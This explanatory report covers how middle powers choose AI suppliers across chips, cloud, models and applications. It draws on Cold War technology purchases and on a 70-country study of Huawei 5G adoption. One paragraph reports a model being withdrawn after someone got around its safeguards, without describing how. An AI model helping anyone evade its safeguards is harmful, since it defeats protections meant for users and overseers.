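# How third countries choose between American and Chinese AI

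## AI stacks and the countries that buy them

Artificial intelligence (AI) services, from chatbots to software that analyses X-rays, depend on a chain of products called the AI stack. The stack has four layers: chips, the data centres and cloud services that house them, models (the trained programs that produce text, images or predictions), and the applications that people use. American and Chinese companies dominate much of the stack, and almost every other state gets part of its own stack from one or both countries. These states are third countries. Middle powers are third countries, such as France and Indonesia, that have significant economic or diplomatic influence but lack a complete stack of their own.

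Money explains much of the gap. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026), Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. These figures exclude government money, which probably counts for more in China than in the other two countries. The researchers treat dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable. A government can still influence how it uses the technology at home.

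### The four layers

Dependence differs from layer to layer. For each layer, a buyer has to ask who sells the product, how many competitors the seller has, what switching suppliers later would cost, and whether the seller can cut the buyer off after the sale.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Concentration | Cost of switching | Cut-off after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers; Chinese makers with much smaller volumes | Very high | High | Delivered chips keep working; new deliveries can stop |
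| Data centres and cloud | American cloud companies; Chinese and local operators | High | High | Yes, where the supplier runs the service |
| Models | American companies for most leading closed models; Chinese companies for many leading open-weight ones | Moderate | Low for simple uses | Yes for closed models; no for downloaded ones |
| Applications | Many firms, foreign and local | Low | Rises with daily use | Yes for online subscriptions |

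American firms design most of the advanced chips that train and run large models, but they do not make them alone. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, traces American dominance in chips to foreign manufacturers and to single-source suppliers of equipment and materials across Asia and Europe. Chinese chipmakers have few chips to spare for export. American export controls, which require permission to send goods, technology or access abroad, keep China's total AI computing power well below the American level.

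IFP, an American think tank that advised the US government on AI exports, objects to selling hardware outright mainly because the seller can no longer monitor or control the chips once they have crossed the border. It also worries, on commercial grounds, that customers who buy American chips but not the rest of the American stack can run Chinese software on them. Both points appeal to third countries, but they apply only to chips a country already has. A government that wants newer chips, or more of them, must go back to the same few sellers and the same licensing office in Washington.

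A cloud customer rents computing power, storage and software from a company that owns and runs the machines, so it can start quickly and pay as it grows. By IFP's figures, American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States as of 2025, and directly operated more than a quarter of those facilities. IFP describes cloud deployments as "sticky" because the customer pays by subscription, stores its data with the provider and builds applications on the provider's tools, all of which make leaving more expensive. The provider can also check who its customers are, record roughly how much computing they use and revoke access. These features reduce the buyer's independence, and they are why IFP recommends that Washington favour cloud services over chip shipments for countries that are not close allies.

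Some governments require by law that data stay inside the country. A foreign provider can comply by building a local data centre or by offering confidential computing, a hardware technique that shields data while a chip processes it. Neither measure stops the provider from ending the service.

Buyers have the most choice in applications, because local firms can write them and large European companies such as SAP and Siemens already sell them. Switching costs come mostly from training staff. A hospital that has trained 2,000 nurses on one system will not replace it with a slightly better one. A supplier's installed base is the equipment and skills already in place, and a large one can outweigh a rival's considerable advantage in price and quality.

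Rhodium Group considers this definition of the stack too narrow. Its own has eight layers, adding raw materials such as those in magnets and batteries, energy, communication networks, and connected devices such as drones and industrial robots. The firm argues that the United States is strongest in chips, cloud and models, so a map that shows little else overstates the American position and leaves out areas where China is already a major supplier. A third country that buys an American chatbot may still run it over Chinese network equipment. Rhodium Group also judges that only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all eight layers, while American strength depends on allies.

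### Closed and open-weight models

At the model layer, control depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's servers, and customers use it over a network. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and change them and run the model on their own machines.

A health ministry that wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about vaccinations and clinic hours might subscribe to an American service. The ministry's application sends each question to the provider's data centre, where the model generates an answer, and then displays the answer to the patient. The ministry pays for each use and needs few engineers, because the provider handles upgrades, security and safety filters. But the provider can also raise the price, change how the model behaves or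 close the account, and the US government can order it to stop providing the service.

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic shut off Fable 5, its most capable public model, for all users days after launch. According to Rhodium Group, someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and an export control then forced the shutdown. The US government later lifted its restrictions, but Rhodium Group describes a backlash among companies and middle powers that saw how suddenly they could lose access.

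Suppose the ministry's engineers instead download a Chinese open-weight model and install it in the national data centre. They can train it further on medical texts in the local language and connect it to the same application. Patients' questions stay in the country. The Chinese developer cannot switch the model off, and if it declines to publish a better version, the old copy will keep working. But the ministry takes on the provider's work of finding chips, paying staff to run them, fixing security flaws and testing whether the answers are medically safe. It also decides which safeguards to keep, since anyone who has the weights can remove safeguards through further training.

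Downloading the model removes one dependence but leaves others. The servers in the national data centre may well contain American chips, and the ministry will need more of them if the chatbot becomes popular. The model's nationality also does not determine who controls the service. If the ministry ran the same Chinese model on a rented American cloud, the cloud company could cut off the service. An American open-weight model on the ministry's own servers would be as safe from withdrawal as the Chinese one.

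Cost, like control, favors open-weight models. Rhodium Group finds that companies use expensive closed models for long and difficult tasks, cheap open-weight models for routine work, and machines on their own premises for sensitive data. A chatbot that answers questions about clinic hours does routine work on sensitive data, so the case for using an open-weight model there is about as strong as any. A ministry that wanted help with drug discovery might well choose a closed model.

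### Four strategies for middle powers

Chatham House sets out four strategies for governments that cannot build a whole stack but do not want to accept whatever the United States and China offer. They can specialise, align, share sovereignty or hedge.

A country specialises by concentrating on one segment of the supply chain, such as specialised chip fabrication, until other countries cannot do without it. The Netherlands has such a position through ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Chatham House recommends this approach to countries with existing industrial strengths, which rules out many third countries.

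A government that aligns chooses one of the two AI superpowers and builds on its technology. It can hope for better access and for help with finance and security, but it will have no ready alternative if its partner changes the terms.

Countries share sovereignty by pooling resources to gain influence that none of them has alone. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues for small groups of states with complementary strengths because full independence is out of reach. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that governments bind themselves to buy from one another's firms, which would give the firms their first customers and revenue that banks will lend against. The drawback is that each government must sometimes buy a partner's product when an American or Chinese one is better or cheaper.

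In international relations, hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers to avoid depending wholly on either. In AI, it means using capabilities from several countries. IFP counts Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria among the "swing states" with strong reasons to hedge, and writes, "Most countries want American technology, but not American dependency." A country that hedges pays for duplicate systems and skills, and either supplier's government may demand that it drop the other supplier.

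Chatham House concedes that none of the four strategies guarantees full sovereignty. Governments can combine them because the layers of the AI stack differ so much. A government can align on chips, where there is almost no second seller, and hedge on models, where there are many sellers.

### The American and Chinese offers

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which set up the American AI Exports Program. The order's purpose, as quoted by CyberScoop, is to see that American "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The Commerce Department runs the programme alongside Pax Silica, a US-led framework on AI supply chains. The department missed an October 2025 deadline for inviting proposals and opened its call on 1 April 2026, with a closing date of 30 June.

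The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required groups of companies, each led by an American "anchor" firm, to offer a complete package that foreign buyers could order from a standing menu. The programme divides the stack into five layers: hardware (including cloud services), data preparation, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department presumes that a package meets its American-content test if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of the company behind a closed model. The rules exclude any member, subcontractor or local partner from a "country of concern", which in practice means China, and any open-weight model developed by a company from such a country.

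Foreign firms may join, and an exception relevant to middle powers lets a foreign "national champion" supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in packages for its own country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could provide the model in a package for France while American partners filled the other layers. Mistral could not lead on models in a package for Morocco.

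The department will promote the packages it designates to foreign governments, prioritise their export licence applications, and refer them to federal lenders, but it does not guarantee a licence or a loan. The federal money available is also small compared with private investment in AI. According to IFP, the two most likely lenders have about $305 billion in authorised funds over six years, for every kind of project. The largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

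The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reports 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times the expected number, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), but GPPi cites former Commerce officials who had expected far more. On 16 November 2026, the department designated the first 33 packages under the program's new name, the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Nineteen companies lead the packages, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

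Salesforce, a software company, leads another consortium. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes a package that runs on Salesforce's cloud system on American infrastructure. It combines Salesforce's data tools and AI agent platform with models from Salesforce and other companies. A buyer would in effect get the layers with the highest switching costs from one supplier. Under a second route, due to open on 30 November, a group formed for a particular foreign deal needs to cover only the layers in that deal.

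Designation under the AI Exports Program does not guarantee a sale, and it is too early to know whether the program changes what anyone buys. Critics doubt that it will. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. IFP would focus on countries where American firms are weak or face strong Chinese competition, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, rather than on Europe or the Gulf. More important for buyers, GPPi raises the possibility that Washington could make access to restricted technology conditional on buying American products across the whole stack. Countries would then find it much harder to hedge by using American products in some layers and Chinese products in others.

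China's offer comes from several sources rather than as a single package. Chinese developers publish cheap open-weight models that come close to the best American ones, and state-backed companies sell network equipment, devices and infrastructure, often financed by Chinese loans. Beijing has also launched WAICO, an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

A buyer facing these offers weighs price, quality, its alliances, the systems it already has installed, the risk of being cut off and pressure from Washington or Beijing. Two questions have to be settled from past and present cases. The first is which of these factors decides the choice; GPPi notes that American pressure over Chinese 5G equipment had mixed results. The second is how the choice affects export controls and safety norms, the shared expectations about testing, safeguards and limits on use. An American cloud company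 can refuse a suspicious customer and keep its filters switched on, but a ministry that owns the chips and holds the model weights makes both decisions itself.

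## Two Cold War purchases: India's American supercomputer and Finland's Soviet reactors

Third countries had to buy advanced technology from rival powers long before AI. In the 1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Officials in Washington feared that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons or that the technology would reach Moscow, and India settled for a weaker machine under American guard. In the 1960s Finland wanted a nuclear power station, and the neighbouring Soviet Union wanted to sell it one. Finland bought the Soviet reactor and put it inside a Western-style containment building. The terms each country got depended on how many sellers it could turn to, how badly the seller wanted the sale, and how much the buyer could build for itself.

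### CoCom and the countries outside it

The United States introduced strict controls on its trade with communist countries in 1948. With American controls alone, Soviet buyers would have turned to Western Europe, so the United States and the European members of NATO, except Iceland, set up a joint system at meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950. The organisation began in secret and without an official name (Jensen-Eriksen 2019, *No room for neutrality?*), and became known as CoCom, after its Coordinating Committee. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and the system lasted until 1994.

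Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom because membership would have contradicted their neutrality. Their industry had survived the Second World War intact, and they could make many of the goods on CoCom's lists. That was a problem for CoCom's members, since a French or British firm had little reason to give up a sale that a Swiss firm would then make.

Sweden and Switzerland needed American goods, and the United States used that need to make them limit exports of their own products as well as re-exports of American ones. In October 1950 Sweden promised not to re-export Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. American officials wanted more, and they limited and delayed shipments of strategic materials until Sweden unofficially agreed, in June 1951, to avoid selling its own strategic products to socialist countries where possible. The Americans also blocked a large number of Swiss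 purchases, and that July Switzerland agreed orally to cut its exports of many strategic goods to the Soviet bloc to an "essential" level.

Neither government had to admit to anything, because Swedish companies that turned down an order from the East had instructions to blame a lack of capacity or raw materials. But the neutrals had to keep proving that they could be trusted, and each bargained with Washington alone, while small CoCom members could join together to block American proposals. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead.

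Jensen-Eriksen concludes that the neutrals cooperated mainly because they feared American retaliation, though many of their officials and industrialists also saw the Soviet Union as a threat. The neutrals kept trading with the East, selling roughly half of the goods that Europe's socialist countries bought from non-communist countries during the Korean War, and still close to 40 percent at the end of the 1950s.

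Washington tightened the system again after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Jensen-Eriksen (2019), in *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*, traces the policy to a 1976 Defense Department task force, which proposed selling neutral countries only the technology that the United States would sell to the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration never went that far, but in 1984 American officials warned Austria that it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless it controlled re-exports better. Section 5(k) of a 1985 law added a reward by letting countries outside CoCom that adopted comparable controls buy American technology as easily as members could. Businesses and diplomats called this "Gold Card" status.

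### India's supercomputer

India asked for American technology from a weaker position than Sweden because it had close ties to the Soviet Union and had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi nevertheless asked President Reagan in person in 1985. The climate scientist Jagadish Shukla recounts the meeting in a memoir. In Magzter's retelling, Gandhi explained at a New York hotel that India needed a supercomputer to forecast monsoons, and Reagan agreed, although the National Security Council and other agencies tried to dissuade him.

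American agencies worried that a supercomputer able to simulate the weather could also help design advanced nuclear weapons. ThePrint reports that Central Intelligence Agency documents declassified in 2012 also show an American fear that the technology would reach the Soviet Union through black markets. India could address the first worry by promising to use the machine only for weather, but it could do much less about the second, because such a promise would not stop theft.

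By December 1986 some American officials were willing to sell India an older machine. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, told the Christian Science Monitor that if the Americans were throwing a computer "into the garbage pit", India would not pull it out. Gandhi's critics at home asked whether India needed the machine at all and objected to modernising with Western imports.

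India and the United States reached an agreement in October 1987, days before Gandhi visited Washington. India had wanted a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors, but Washington approved the single-processor X-MP/14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Until then, Cray Research had sold that model only to America's Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. A second agreement set guidelines for later American computer exports to India. The newspaper put the price at $20 million, whereas Shukla's memoir gives a list price of about $10 million.

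The machine went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi. ThePrint reports that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer stayed under direct American security until 1994 and that Washington barred its use for space and nuclear research.

India's space agency needed to process images from airborne radar, and its own mainframe took 12 to 18 hours for each one. The Cray in Delhi might have been faster, but according to Geospatial World, a gatekeeper appointed by the United States watched who came in and what they processed. The agency ruled out the Cray and considered computers built in India, including the Flosolver at the National Aeronautical Laboratory.

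The controls delayed India's weather project by about two years, the time between Gandhi's request and the agreement, although ordinary negotiation would have taken some of that time. The forecasters still got a useful machine. An interviewee named Ahluwalia told ThePrint that Indian forecasts had been unreliable before 1989. The delay was longer for space and nuclear researchers, who could not use the Cray at all.

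The dispute also pushed India to build its own machines. Gandhi had the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) start work on an Indian supercomputer, which became the PARAM series. Ahluwalia believed that this project and the age of the Cray model helped overcome American reluctance. If so, PARAM helped India even before it produced a working computer, because a seller loses less by approving a sale when the buyer may soon have a substitute. But this is one person's recollection decades later, and Shukla explained the same events to ThePrint as a contest in Washington between a president who wanted to sell and security agencies that did not.

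It is also uncertain how much the controls contributed to PARAM. The Indian government might have funded a computer industry without them, and Indian laboratories had other projects, such as the Flosolver. But the restrictions left some users, such as the space agency, unable to use the Cray, and these users became customers for Indian-built computers.

American policy changed within a few years. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* reports that in 1994, the year the American guard at the weather centre ended, IBM installed a supercomputer, under a Commerce Department licence, at an Indian research institute already notorious for its missile work. IBM's upgrades had raised the computer's speed from 1.4 billion operations per second to 5.8 billion by June 1997. Cray returned to the Indian market in 1996 with much more advanced models than the one in Delhi. The 1987 restrictions had kept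 one machine from certain users for about seven years, and it was obsolete by the time they ended.

### Finland's Soviet reactors

Finland had more potential sellers than India but was less free to choose among them. The Soviet Union had tried twice to occupy Finland during the Second World War, and Finnish leaders believed that the country's independence depended on good relations with Moscow. As part of that relationship, the Soviet Union accounted for about a fifth of Finland's foreign trade, selling crude oil and buying industrial goods.

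In July 1965 Imatran Voima, a power company majority-owned by the Finnish state, invited eleven companies to bid for a nuclear power station. *Fuel for commercial politics* (Roitto, Nevalainen and Kaarkoski, 2020) cites the view that no other country in the mid-1960s was offered a wider selection of reactors. American, Canadian, West German and Swedish firms sent detailed proposals. The Soviet government bypassed the company and approached President Urho Kekkonen and his ministers, which turned a commercial tender into a matter of foreign policy.

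In early 1966, Finnish engineers visited the Novo-Voronezh power station to see what Moscow was selling. One of them, Daniel Jåfs, describes the visit in his doctoral thesis, *Introduktionen av kärnkraften i Finland* (2009). The reactor building had ordinary glass windows and no containment, the airtight steel or concrete shell that holds in radioactive steam if a pipe bursts. Western reactors had containments as standard. A colleague of Jåfs measured alarming radioactivity near the main pumps. Erkki Laurila, who led the delegation, told the Soviet experts that Finnish authorities would insist on a containment for any reactor in Finland.

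The Soviet reactor was not the cheapest option either. Imatran Voima's preliminary ranking that spring, based on the expected cost of electricity, put the West German firm AEG first at 1.801 penni per kilowatt-hour, with the Swedish and British designs close behind. The Soviet design came fourth at 2.038 penni, about 13 percent above AEG.

The West German bid failed because of politics and fuel. Finland had to be careful in its relations with both German states, and Roitto and colleagues judge that buying from West Germany would have been a diplomatic catastrophe. AEG's reactor also needed enriched uranium, which in practice had to come from the United States or the Soviet Union, and the two superpowers gave conflicting answers about whether they would sell fuel for another country's reactor. The company and the Finnish government could not agree, so the government used its majority shareholding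 to stop the project.

Talks resumed after a short break, with a British design as the favourite. But British technology would have allowed the production of plutonium, which was hard to reconcile with Finland's public case against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it left the fuel problem unsolved. The Soviet side meanwhile improved its terms, offering fuel at the American price and agreeing to take back the spent fuel free of charge. Finland agreed in the spring of 1969 to buy the Soviet reactor. Political pressure only partly explains the choice, because the Soviet offer was also the one that solved the fuel problem, from supply to the return of spent fuel.

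#### A Soviet core with Western safety systems

Finland's radiation-safety authority insisted on a containment, so Soviet designers had to fit one around a reactor they had designed without it. Sjoblom and Toivola explain in *Operations experience in Finland* how this requirement shaped the plant at Loviisa, on the south coast. The Soviet design had six horizontal steam generators, so any containment around them had to be very wide. Some components would not have survived the heat and pressure of an accident inside an ordinary containment, and redesigning them would have taken too long.

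The engineers chose an ice condenser, a large store of ice inside the containment shell. If a pipe breaks, the ice condenses the escaping steam, which keeps the pressure low enough for a lighter shell. The containment has a design pressure of 1.7 bar and can withstand the complete rupture of the main cooling pipe. Loviisa also had more automation than the Soviet plants it was modelled on.

The finished station was a stack of its own, with suppliers from both blocs:

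| Part of the Loviisa plant | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Reactor, turbines and generators | Soviet Union |
| Fuel, and removal of spent fuel | Soviet Union |
| Containment structures | Wärtsilä, a Finnish firm, using American licences |
| Ice condenser | Westinghouse technology, from the United States |
| Instrumentation | Siemens, from West Germany |
| Control computers and training simulator | Nokia, a Finnish firm |
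| Main circulation pumps | Ahlström, a Finnish firm |

Roitto and colleagues find the Soviet side "surprisingly positive" about the changes. They also show that Moscow had reason to be flexible, because it hoped to export reactors and wanted a showcase abroad. Refusing would have meant losing more than one sale. Finland also compromised. Imatran Voima had wanted a turnkey plant, which a supplier builds and hands over complete, but instead shared responsibility for the project.

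Finnish companies supplied a large part of the Loviisa plant. Sjoblom and Toivola, who worked at Finland's two nuclear stations, put the domestic share of its costs at about 60 percent, while Fortum, the present owner, puts it at about half. Jåfs, who worked for one of the Finnish firms and so had a stake in the argument, argues that they made up for gaps in Soviet competence and that their work helps explain the plant's excellent operating record. Two Finnish historians, Michelsen and Särkikoski, go further. Elektor's *Finns are not nuclear power friendly* reports their view that Imatran Voima's own engineers in effect developed the reactors that the Soviet Union officially delivered.

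Construction began in 1970 according to Roitto and colleagues, and in 1971 according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland*. The first unit began producing electricity in February 1977 and the second in November 1980. Both still run, at 507 megawatts each, 18 percent above their original capacity. The equipment around the Soviet core has been easier to replace than the core itself. In 2008 Imatran Voima's successor hired Areva, a French company, and Siemens to install new digital controls. In 2014 it ended that contract and hired Rolls-Royce to do the work.

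#### Swedish reactors as a counterweight

The 1969 decision also allowed a private company, Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), to order the next station from another supplier, while the state-owned company would buy from the Soviet Union. Politics still ruled out West Germany and Britain, so in practice TVO's choice was ASEA, a Swedish firm. TVO also invited a Soviet bid, but according to Roitto and colleagues it had chosen a reactor size that it knew Soviet industry could not supply. TVO built two Swedish reactors at Olkiluoto on the west coast, completing them in 1978 and 1980.

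TVO did not want to depend on ASEA either, so it split up the fuel supply. It bought uranium in Canada, had it enriched in the Soviet Union and sent it to Sweden to be made into fuel elements. Using Soviet enrichment was politically necessary. To win Moscow's consent, the Finns raised the possibility that Imatran Voima would go on buying Soviet reactors. Imatran Voima planned to buy a larger one, but after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 Finland shelved its plans for new nuclear stations.

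Finland had hedged between Soviet and Western suppliers, both across its two nuclear stations and within one of them, Loviisa. That took skilled engineers, a determined regulator and companies able to build to Western standards. Suzuki (2024), in *Nuclear Energy in Society*, compares Loviisa to a chimera and treats it as a symbol of the balance Finland sought in its foreign relations.

#### The limits of the balance

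Finland's trade with the East also ran into American limits in a dispute that did not concern American technology. In May 1985 the Finnish company Rauma-Repola contracted to build two submersibles for the Soviet Academy of Sciences that could dive to six kilometres. The company designed them without components embargoed by CoCom and told the Central Intelligence Agency about the project in detail. The agency's officers raised no objection, apparently because they doubted that a steel hull could survive the pressure.

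In February 1986 the American government reversed its position because officials had realised that the submersibles might work and that the Soviet navy could use them to cut undersea cables or remove the sensors that tracked its submarines. According to Jensen-Eriksen, who draws on Finnish archives, the American ambassador told President Mauno Koivisto that Washington had frozen export licences for goods bound for Finland until the two sides settled the matter. Koivisto replied that Finland would stop re-exports of embargoed Western technology but had no legal means to break a private company's contract.

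The compromise of June 1987 let Rauma-Repola deliver the two vessels late and with reduced performance, but barred follow-up orders. In an exchange of letters, Finland agreed to control re-exports and to keep the American embassy informed about sales of Finnish technology. The Confederation of Finnish Industries, a private association, would screen applications, so that the government could say it had not joined the Western export-control regime. In return, Finland got the coveted 5(k) status, which Switzerland was the only other non-member to have received.

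The United States had accepted Soviet reactors in Finland, but it objected when advanced technology went to the East. This mattered to Finnish companies because the United States could punish all of them for one company's contract.

### West Germany, Brazil and a floor for nuclear sales

Finland used the rivalry between sellers to get a safer reactor, while Brazil used it to get nuclear technology that its usual supplier would not provide. Brazil's first power reactor, Angra I, came from Westinghouse under an American-approved contract, and Brazilian officials hoped that plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel would follow. Both kinds of plant can serve civilian power stations and produce material for a bomb.

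India's 1974 nuclear test changed American policy. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, a history of Henry Kissinger's failed attempt to accommodate Brazil's nuclear ambitions, says Brazilian officials were surprised when the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and members of Congress began to press for tighter rules. Brazil turned to West Germany, and on 27 June 1975 the two countries signed an agreement for further reactors at Angra, a growing share of the work for Brazilian industry, and enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes it as the largest nuclear technology transfer contract in history.

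Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, finds in the archives that West Germany had its own reasons to sell, including boosting its nuclear industry and strengthening the governing coalition. Gall (1976) saw the deal at the time as a major step towards diplomatic independence by two loyal American allies.

American officials tried to slow the sale before the signing. The State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany* records a meeting in which they proposed to call the nuclear suppliers together in late April. The West Germans worried about a long delay and expected their cabinet to decide within two weeks. Washington could not stop the deal. However, it pressed Bonn to drop centrifuges, an efficient enrichment technology, from the package and to add a separate safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors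 check that nuclear material stays in civilian use.

The safeguards would have put every plant that West Germany delivered under permanent inspection. The Ford and Carter administrations still objected, because Brazil had not accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities. Inspectors cannot easily monitor what engineers know, and according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the administrations feared that Brazil would use what it learned from the German plants to build a secret military plant elsewhere.

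The Americans had more success with the rules for later sales. The main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common guidelines in 1978. Suppliers would require international safeguards on listed nuclear exports and restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer refused by one member could no longer count on getting better terms from another.

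The exporters set common minimum conditions too late to affect the Brazilian agreement. In July 1976, while they were still negotiating, West Germany signed a very similar agreement with Iran, according to the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran*. Competition had weakened the conditions because each seller expected a rival to take the order if it asked for more, just as CoCom's members had worried about Sweden and Switzerland. Common minimum conditions removed part of the incentive to offer weaker ones. The arrangement worked without a treaty, and it included both superpowers because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

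### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these histories is about AI, so the parallels that follow are inferences. The cases most closely resemble AI when the seller keeps the machine, as a cloud provider does. The Cray in Delhi sat in one room, where an American could guard it. A cloud provider has the same kind of control over a network, without needing a guard on site. Officials who enforce today's controls on exported chips cannot watch a single room, because a buyer may own thousands of chips and can move them.

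Open-weight models are very different from the Cray and Loviisa because they can be copied. Supercomputers were rare in the 1980s and only a handful of companies made them. The conditions on India's Cray depended on there being a single machine. A reactor takes years to build in plain sight. A ministry can download a model in an afternoon and pass it to a hundred hospitals by the evening, without having to apply for a licence or build anything.

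The Soviet Union kept leverage over Loviisa after the sale because it supplied the fuel. The nearest equivalent for a downloaded model is the supply of new chips, which often come from a different seller than the model. Models also become outdated much faster than reactors. Loviisa is about fifty years old and still earns money, whereas a country that adopts an AI model will probably have to choose again within a few years.

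Finland's containment is a more useful precedent, but it also has limits. The authority could insist on a safety shell because nobody could run a reactor in Finland without its permission, and because the Soviet Union wanted the sale enough to change the design. A regulator today can set similar conditions for a hospital's diagnostic system, test it, and demand extra filters, whichever country the underlying model comes from. But it cannot inspect every copy of the model on private computers, and a developer that gives its model away has no contract to lose by ignoring a small country's demands.

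The closest nuclear parallel to an open-weight model is the know-how in the Brazilian deal, which inspectors could not confine to the plants they monitored. But anyone copying the technology still needed specialised materials, heavy equipment and years of work, each of which gave other governments a chance to notice. The suppliers' minimum standards depended on there being few exporters, all of whom needed a government's approval to sell. Minimum standards for open-weight models would need the agreement of every government with a capable developer, since a single release can supply the whole world. They would also apply only to models not yet published, whereas the nuclear exporters could at least hope to renegotiate contracts they had already signed.

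## Which countries accepted Huawei: evidence from 70 states

India and Finland each bargained in unusual circumstances, so their purchases cannot show which pressures matter across many countries. The dispute over Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, allows a broader test. From about 2018, governments and mobile operators had to choose suppliers for 5G mobile networks, and most chose from the same short list. Like a cloud service, a mobile network ties its buyer to a supplier for years. Huawei had 29 percent of the telecoms equipment market in 2018, about as much as Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden combined (Tirkey 2020, *The 5G Dilemma*).

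American officials urged other countries to exclude Huawei, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party could use the company's equipment to spy on foreign networks. Huawei denied this. In May 2019 President Trump in effect barred the company from American 5G networks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that countries using its equipment could lose intelligence sharing and military ties. In August 2020 the United States launched the Clean Network, which asked governments and operators to keep Chinese suppliers out. Bilal (2025), in *5G Geopolitics*, interprets the security warnings as a strategic move to curb the growing influence of Chinese firms. China hinted that it would retaliate against countries that excluded Huawei.

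### A scale from full use to full ban

Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, scored the positions of 70 states on Huawei as of 15 October 2021. They chose roughly the largest third of the world's economies, reasoning that Washington and Beijing care most about these countries. They searched Google News for "Huawei", "5G" and each country's name, and usually based the score on three or four articles. They then compared their scores with earlier academic work.

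| Score | Meaning | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use of Huawei, with 5G launched or close to launch | 18 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland |
| 2 | Open approach, with Huawei likely to play a part | 23 | Austria, Brazil, Nigeria, South Korea |
| 3 | Considerable government restrictions, or major operators choosing other suppliers | 23 | France, Germany, India, Vietnam |
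| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden |

After about three years of American pressure, 41 of the 70 states were using Huawei or were open to it.

### Three theories

Christie and colleagues tested three explanations from realism, the school of international relations that emphasises power and security.

Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory holds that states respond to the threat they perceive from others, which depends on total power, distance, offensive military strength and apparent intentions. A threatened state can join others against the source of the threat, or side with it to appease it or share in its gains. Fear of China could therefore make a country reject Huawei or accept it, which makes the theory hard to refute. The study measured each state's economic size, military spending and distance from Beijing, but found no workable measure of intentions.

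According to patron-client theory, a strong state protects weaker ones and expects loyalty in return, especially in dealings with its main rival. Under this theory, countries that rely on the United States for security would reject Huawei because Washington asks them to. The researchers measured reliance by whether a country had an alliance or strategic partnership with the United States, how many American troops it hosted, and what share of its arms imports were American.

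The economist Albert Hirschman argued that when a small economy trades with a large one, the small one has more to lose from an interruption and so tends to adopt the larger partner's foreign policy. If he was right, heavy trade with China should make a country more open to Huawei, and heavy trade with the United States should make it less open.

### Troops, arms and trade

A full ban is stricter than a set of restrictions, but nobody can say by how much. Christie and colleagues therefore used ordered logit, a statistical method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distances between them. The method assumes that each state has an underlying degree of resistance to Huawei, somewhere along a continuous line. Cut points divide the line into categories, so a state below the lowest cut point scores 1 and a state above the highest scores 4. In its usual form the model is:

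ln [P(Y ≤ m) / P(Y > m)] = τₘ − (β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

Y is the score, τₘ is the cut point at the top of category m, each X is a characteristic such as the number of American troops, and each β is the estimated weight of that characteristic. A positive weight means that a higher value of the characteristic makes a ban more likely. The weight for an American alliance is 1.048. If two states have equal troop numbers and arms imports but only one is an American ally, the ally has about 2.9 times (e^1.048) the odds of being in a more restrictive category.

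The researchers ran a separate model for each theory and found the most consistent results for patron-client theory. They then calculated how the chances of the two extreme scores change with each tie to the United States, holding the other ties at their averages.

| Tie to the United States | Chance of full use | Chance of full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Alliance | 20.4% | 6.0% |
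| Fewest troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No American arms imports | 31.5% | 3.7% |
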